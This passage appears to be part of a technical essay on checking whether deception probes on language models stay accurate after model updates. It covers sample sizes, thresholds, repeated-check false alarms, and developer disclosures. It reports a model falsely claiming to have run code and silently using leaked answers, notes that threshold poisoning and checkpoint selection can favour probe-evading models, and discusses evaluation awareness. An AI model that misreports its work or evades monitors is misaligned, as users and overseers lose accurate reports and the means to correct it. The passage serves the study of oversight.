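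When the frozen probe has lost accuracy but the refit probe works, label-free realignment takes less work than retraining the probe on trusted labels. Retraining the probe is safer if the model's training may have changed its beliefs or the way it lies, because realignment could hide that change. Either repair can shift the probe's scores, so the developer then needs to set a new threshold.

If both probes get worse, the developer first has to rule out a change in the model's beliefs by checking its answers when it isn't under pressure and its behavior on related tasks. The developer should withdraw the probe if newly fitted probes at several layers still miss statements that the model otherwise appears to know are false. If the probe fails on only one kind of lie, it can stay in use for the others, but a low score should no longer count as evidence that the model isn't telling that kind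 of lie.

A new threshold is reliable only if the responses used to set it are honest. Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a reference set of 1,000 benign prompts with harmful prompts that the probe scored especially high. This raised the threshold so much that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. A developer could accidentally cause a milder version of this problem by sampling "honest" responses from a model that has begun to lie undetected. Fixed texts or responses that someone has checked are safer.

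### How many examples are enough?

Hanley and McNeil's formula gives the approximate standard error of an AUROC $A$ measured on $m$ deceptive and $n$ honest examples:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}},$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}.$$

With 150 examples of each kind and an AUROC of 0.95, the standard error is 0.013. At an AUROC of 0.90 it is 0.018. To find out whether a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 could be chance, the developer needs the standard error of the difference,

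$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two AUROC measurements. If the checkpoints were tested on different examples, $\rho$ would be 0 and the drop would be 2.2 standard errors. Using the same texts both times makes luck affect both results in a similar way. With a correlation of 0.5, the drop is about three standard errors, so 150 examples of each kind are enough to see it.

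The formula assumes independent examples. If the 150 lies come from only 15 scenarios, they contain much less information than 150 separate lies. The developer can allow for this by resampling whole scenarios to estimate the uncertainty.

Checking a strict threshold takes many more honest responses. At a 1% false positive rate, 150 honest responses produce an average of 1.5 false alarms. Even if the rate hasn't changed, there is a 19% chance of seeing three or more. If the rate has doubled to 2%, there is still a 20% chance of seeing one or none.

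The developer needs about 2,100 honest responses to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling in the false positive rate from 1% to 2%, with a 1% chance of reporting an increase when there is none. If the rate starts at 5%, about 400 responses are enough to detect a doubling, but a monitor that flags 5% of honest responses may be impractical.

Setting the initial threshold also takes a large sample. With 1,000 honest responses, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate sits near the tenth-highest score, so a few unusual responses can move it a long way. The true false positive rate will typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%. Shire and Kim used 1,000 benign prompts in their first set of experiments and 5,000 in the second, where the threshold sat near the fiftieth-highest score.

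They also tested how well 1,000 stored prompts can reveal a threshold problem. Comparing the number of prompts the probe flagged before and after an update detected 93.6% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised a false alarm in 11.4% of the other cases. Estimating the rate from the average and spread of the scores worked about as well. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught only 1.9% of the threshold problems, so a developer needs to measure ranking and false positives separately.

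### False alarms from repeated checks

A test that wrongly reports a drop 5% of the time seems acceptable for a single check. Over 20 independent checks, however, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64 .$$

With five probes at 20 checkpoints, the developer should expect about five false alarms even if nothing has changed. The chance of at least one is somewhat lower than it would be if the checks were independent, because checks that share test examples and a starting score tend to produce false alarms together.

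A simple correction is to divide the 5% false alarm rate by the number of checks, which gives 0.25% at each of 20 checkpoints. With the sample sizes above and a correlation of 0.5, the test then reports a drop only when measured AUROC has fallen by about 0.037, instead of 0.021. It therefore detects a true fall from 0.95 to 0.90 only 79% of the time, compared with 96% without the correction.

If more labelled examples are available, the developer can check each alarm on a second set of the same size. An unchanged probe would then have to fail by chance twice, so the false alarm rate per checkpoint is again 0.25%. This would detect the true fall about 92% of the time.

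Developers should compare each checkpoint with the starting model, not just with the checkpoint before it. A probe that loses 0.005 of AUROC at each of 20 checkpoints loses 0.10 in total, but no single drop would stand out.

Testing many layers also produces false alarms. When Mistral-7B v0.2 replaced v0.1, the false positive rate barely changed at the layer Shire and Kim had chosen but nearly tripled at the worst layer. A developer who looked only at the worst layer would have concluded that the deployed probe had failed.

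The choice of statistic also matters. Shire and Kim tried a test for any change in the distribution of scores. It detected 96.6% of the threshold problems but also raised an alarm in 45.7% of the cases with no such problem, because scores can shift without changing the false positive rate much.

A developer who keeps discarding checkpoints that the probe flags will favor models that evade it, even though the probe is not part of the training reward. A second probe that isn't used to choose checkpoints would help reveal this.

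### Finding fresh examples of lies

A developer can collect honest responses at every checkpoint, but lies may be scarce. Suppose 500 pressure prompts produce 150 lies before training and 10 afterwards. If the probe's AUROC is still 0.95, its standard error rises from 0.013 to 0.048, so a drop of 0.05 would be about one standard error. The prompts may produce fewer lies because the model has become more honest, or because it now lies in situations they don't cover.

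The developer could feed the new model the old model's lies as text. This tests whether the frozen probe still responds to those texts in the same way. But the new model didn't choose to tell those lies, so its activations may differ from those it has when it lies itself.

A developer can identify some lies from a record of what the model did. In one conversation in Anthropic's system card, an early version of Mythos 5.1 had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and produced two candidate strategies. It told the user that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. That fact is enough to label the claim false without reading the model's activations. A developer could collect similar cases at each checkpoint by comparing the model's claims about its work with the logs.

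Anthropic also gave models coding tasks where the answer was already in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used the answer without telling the user. These cases could help test a deception probe, but a truth probe may miss them because the model can leave out the source without stating anything false.

Another option is to train a copy of the current checkpoint to lie. In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, Boxo warns that using such models requires strong assumptions about their internals. The developer has to establish that the model misbehaves for the intended reason, which may itself require understanding those internals well. Boxo also raises two objections to deception labels in general. A deceptive model can be hard to distinguish from one whose output merely looks deceptive, and a prompt that makes a model lie may leave traces in the activations that the probe learns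 to detect instead of the lie.

All of these methods find lies that the developer can detect in some other way, so the measured recall may overstate the probe's recall on lies nobody has caught. The developer could partly test this by leaving one kind of lie out of the probe's training and seeing whether the probe finds it.

### What counts as a high score?

A developer who has no examples of lies might still worry if a new model's average deception score is unusually high. Boxo points out that judging whether a score is unusual requires a range of scores from benign models, and that this range may depend on how each model was trained. Training may lead a model to write longer responses, use a different style or switch languages, and any of these could change a probe's scores.

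Suppose a new model's average score on 5,000 responses is 1.2, while the averages of five benign models centre on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the new model's average is only 0.014, so 1.2 looks extremely high by that measure.

But that standard error covers only the random variation between responses. To compare the new model with other models, the developer has to use the variation between models. Allowing for the small number of benign models, the test statistic is

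$$t = \frac{1.2 - 0.5}{0.4\sqrt{1 + 1/5}} = 1.6 .$$

A benign model would score this high about 9% of the time. Collecting another 5,000 responses would hardly change this result, but training additional benign models would change it.

These comparison models should resemble the new one in every way except the suspected dishonesty. In a small example, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the same starting model on puzzles, with rewards that favored either bluffing or honesty. Running such controls for a large commercial model would be expensive, so a developer may have to use smaller training runs and accept more uncertainty.

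### What developers publish

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of probes in a commercial model. It describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not probes that measure whether Gemini is honest. The Google DeepMind researchers trained them on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they wanted to monitor, and their findings informed the probes that Google deployed.

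The chosen threshold minimised a weighted average of errors, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. On separate test data, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts and 42.5% of those that another model had disguised.

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. Performance could differ substantially between starting points. A developer who uses a small neural network as a probe should therefore refit it several times at each checkpoint, to avoid mistaking a poor fit from an unlucky start for a lost signal.

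The main results do not include the probe's accuracy by model version or checkpoint, or describe what happens to it when Google updates the model. Shire and Kim note that their scenario, in which a developer replaces the model but keeps the old probe and threshold, is an assumption. It is therefore unclear how often companies keep using an old probe after updating a model.

Anthropic also uses probes in its safeguards. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, the company's published design covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and monitors both the user's input and the model's output. The review notes that neither company's system addresses misaligned models, including ones that learn to evade probes during reinforcement learning.

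Anthropic looks for dishonesty with different tools, including the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that it consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. A new model would therefore normally need a new autoencoder, although the excerpted description of the method does not rule out applying an old one to a later checkpoint.

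The Mythos 5.1 system card reports that a Claude-based investigator used an autoencoder to look for differences between the model's internal state and what it said. In a conversation about a browser game, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model knew it had never run the test. All the activations came from an early snapshot, not the released model. Anthropic describes the patterns it found but gives no accuracy figure in that part of the card.

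Anthropic has also monitored activations during training. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the company periodically sampled reinforcement learning transcripts and flagged those in the 99th percentile for features such as deception and reward hacking. This is a good way to find transcripts worth reading. But if the percentile is recalculated for each sample, about 1% of transcripts are always flagged, so the number of flags can't show whether deception is becoming more common.

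Published comparisons between models exist for a different property, awareness of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge using readings of the model's internals found that this awareness shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema argues that the card leaves the effect on the model's behavior unclear. Some of the increase could also come from differences in how well the tools read each model, which is Boxo's calibration problem.

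OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* measures how well a monitor can use a model's written reasoning. Its tests are a useful precedent for tracking a monitor's performance, but they do not involve probes. The equivalent for an honesty probe would be the accuracy of both the frozen and the refit probe at each checkpoint. Neither the main results for Gemini nor the Mythos 5.1 card's section on internals includes these figures.

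### Are the checks worth the cost?

Checking a probe takes little computing. If the reference set has 5,300 responses of about 500 tokens each, a checkpoint has to process about 2.7 million tokens, and fitting a linear probe adds little. By comparison, Anthropic's behavioral audit of Mythos 5.1 involved about 4,100 investigations, most with many conversations. Writing scenarios, labelling lies and training benign models for comparison takes more work. Boxo's central argument is that probes postpone the work of understanding a model until someone has to validate them.

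This gives developers a reason to rely instead on behavioral tests, which measure what the model does. Boxo thinks extensive tests may turn out to be good enough. Developers can directly measure a probe's accuracy only on answers whose honesty they can check, and on those answers the probe may add little.

The case for a probe therefore depends on whether one trained on lies that people can check also detects lies that they can't. Poor transfer between kinds of lie is a serious reason not to assume this. But a probe can run on ordinary conversations, which is useful because a model that recognises a behavioral test may act honestly only during the test.

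A developer with a limited budget should probably run the behavioral tests first. They are useful even if every probe fails, and they produce the labelled responses needed to check a probe. Scoring those responses with both a frozen probe and a refit one then takes very little extra work.
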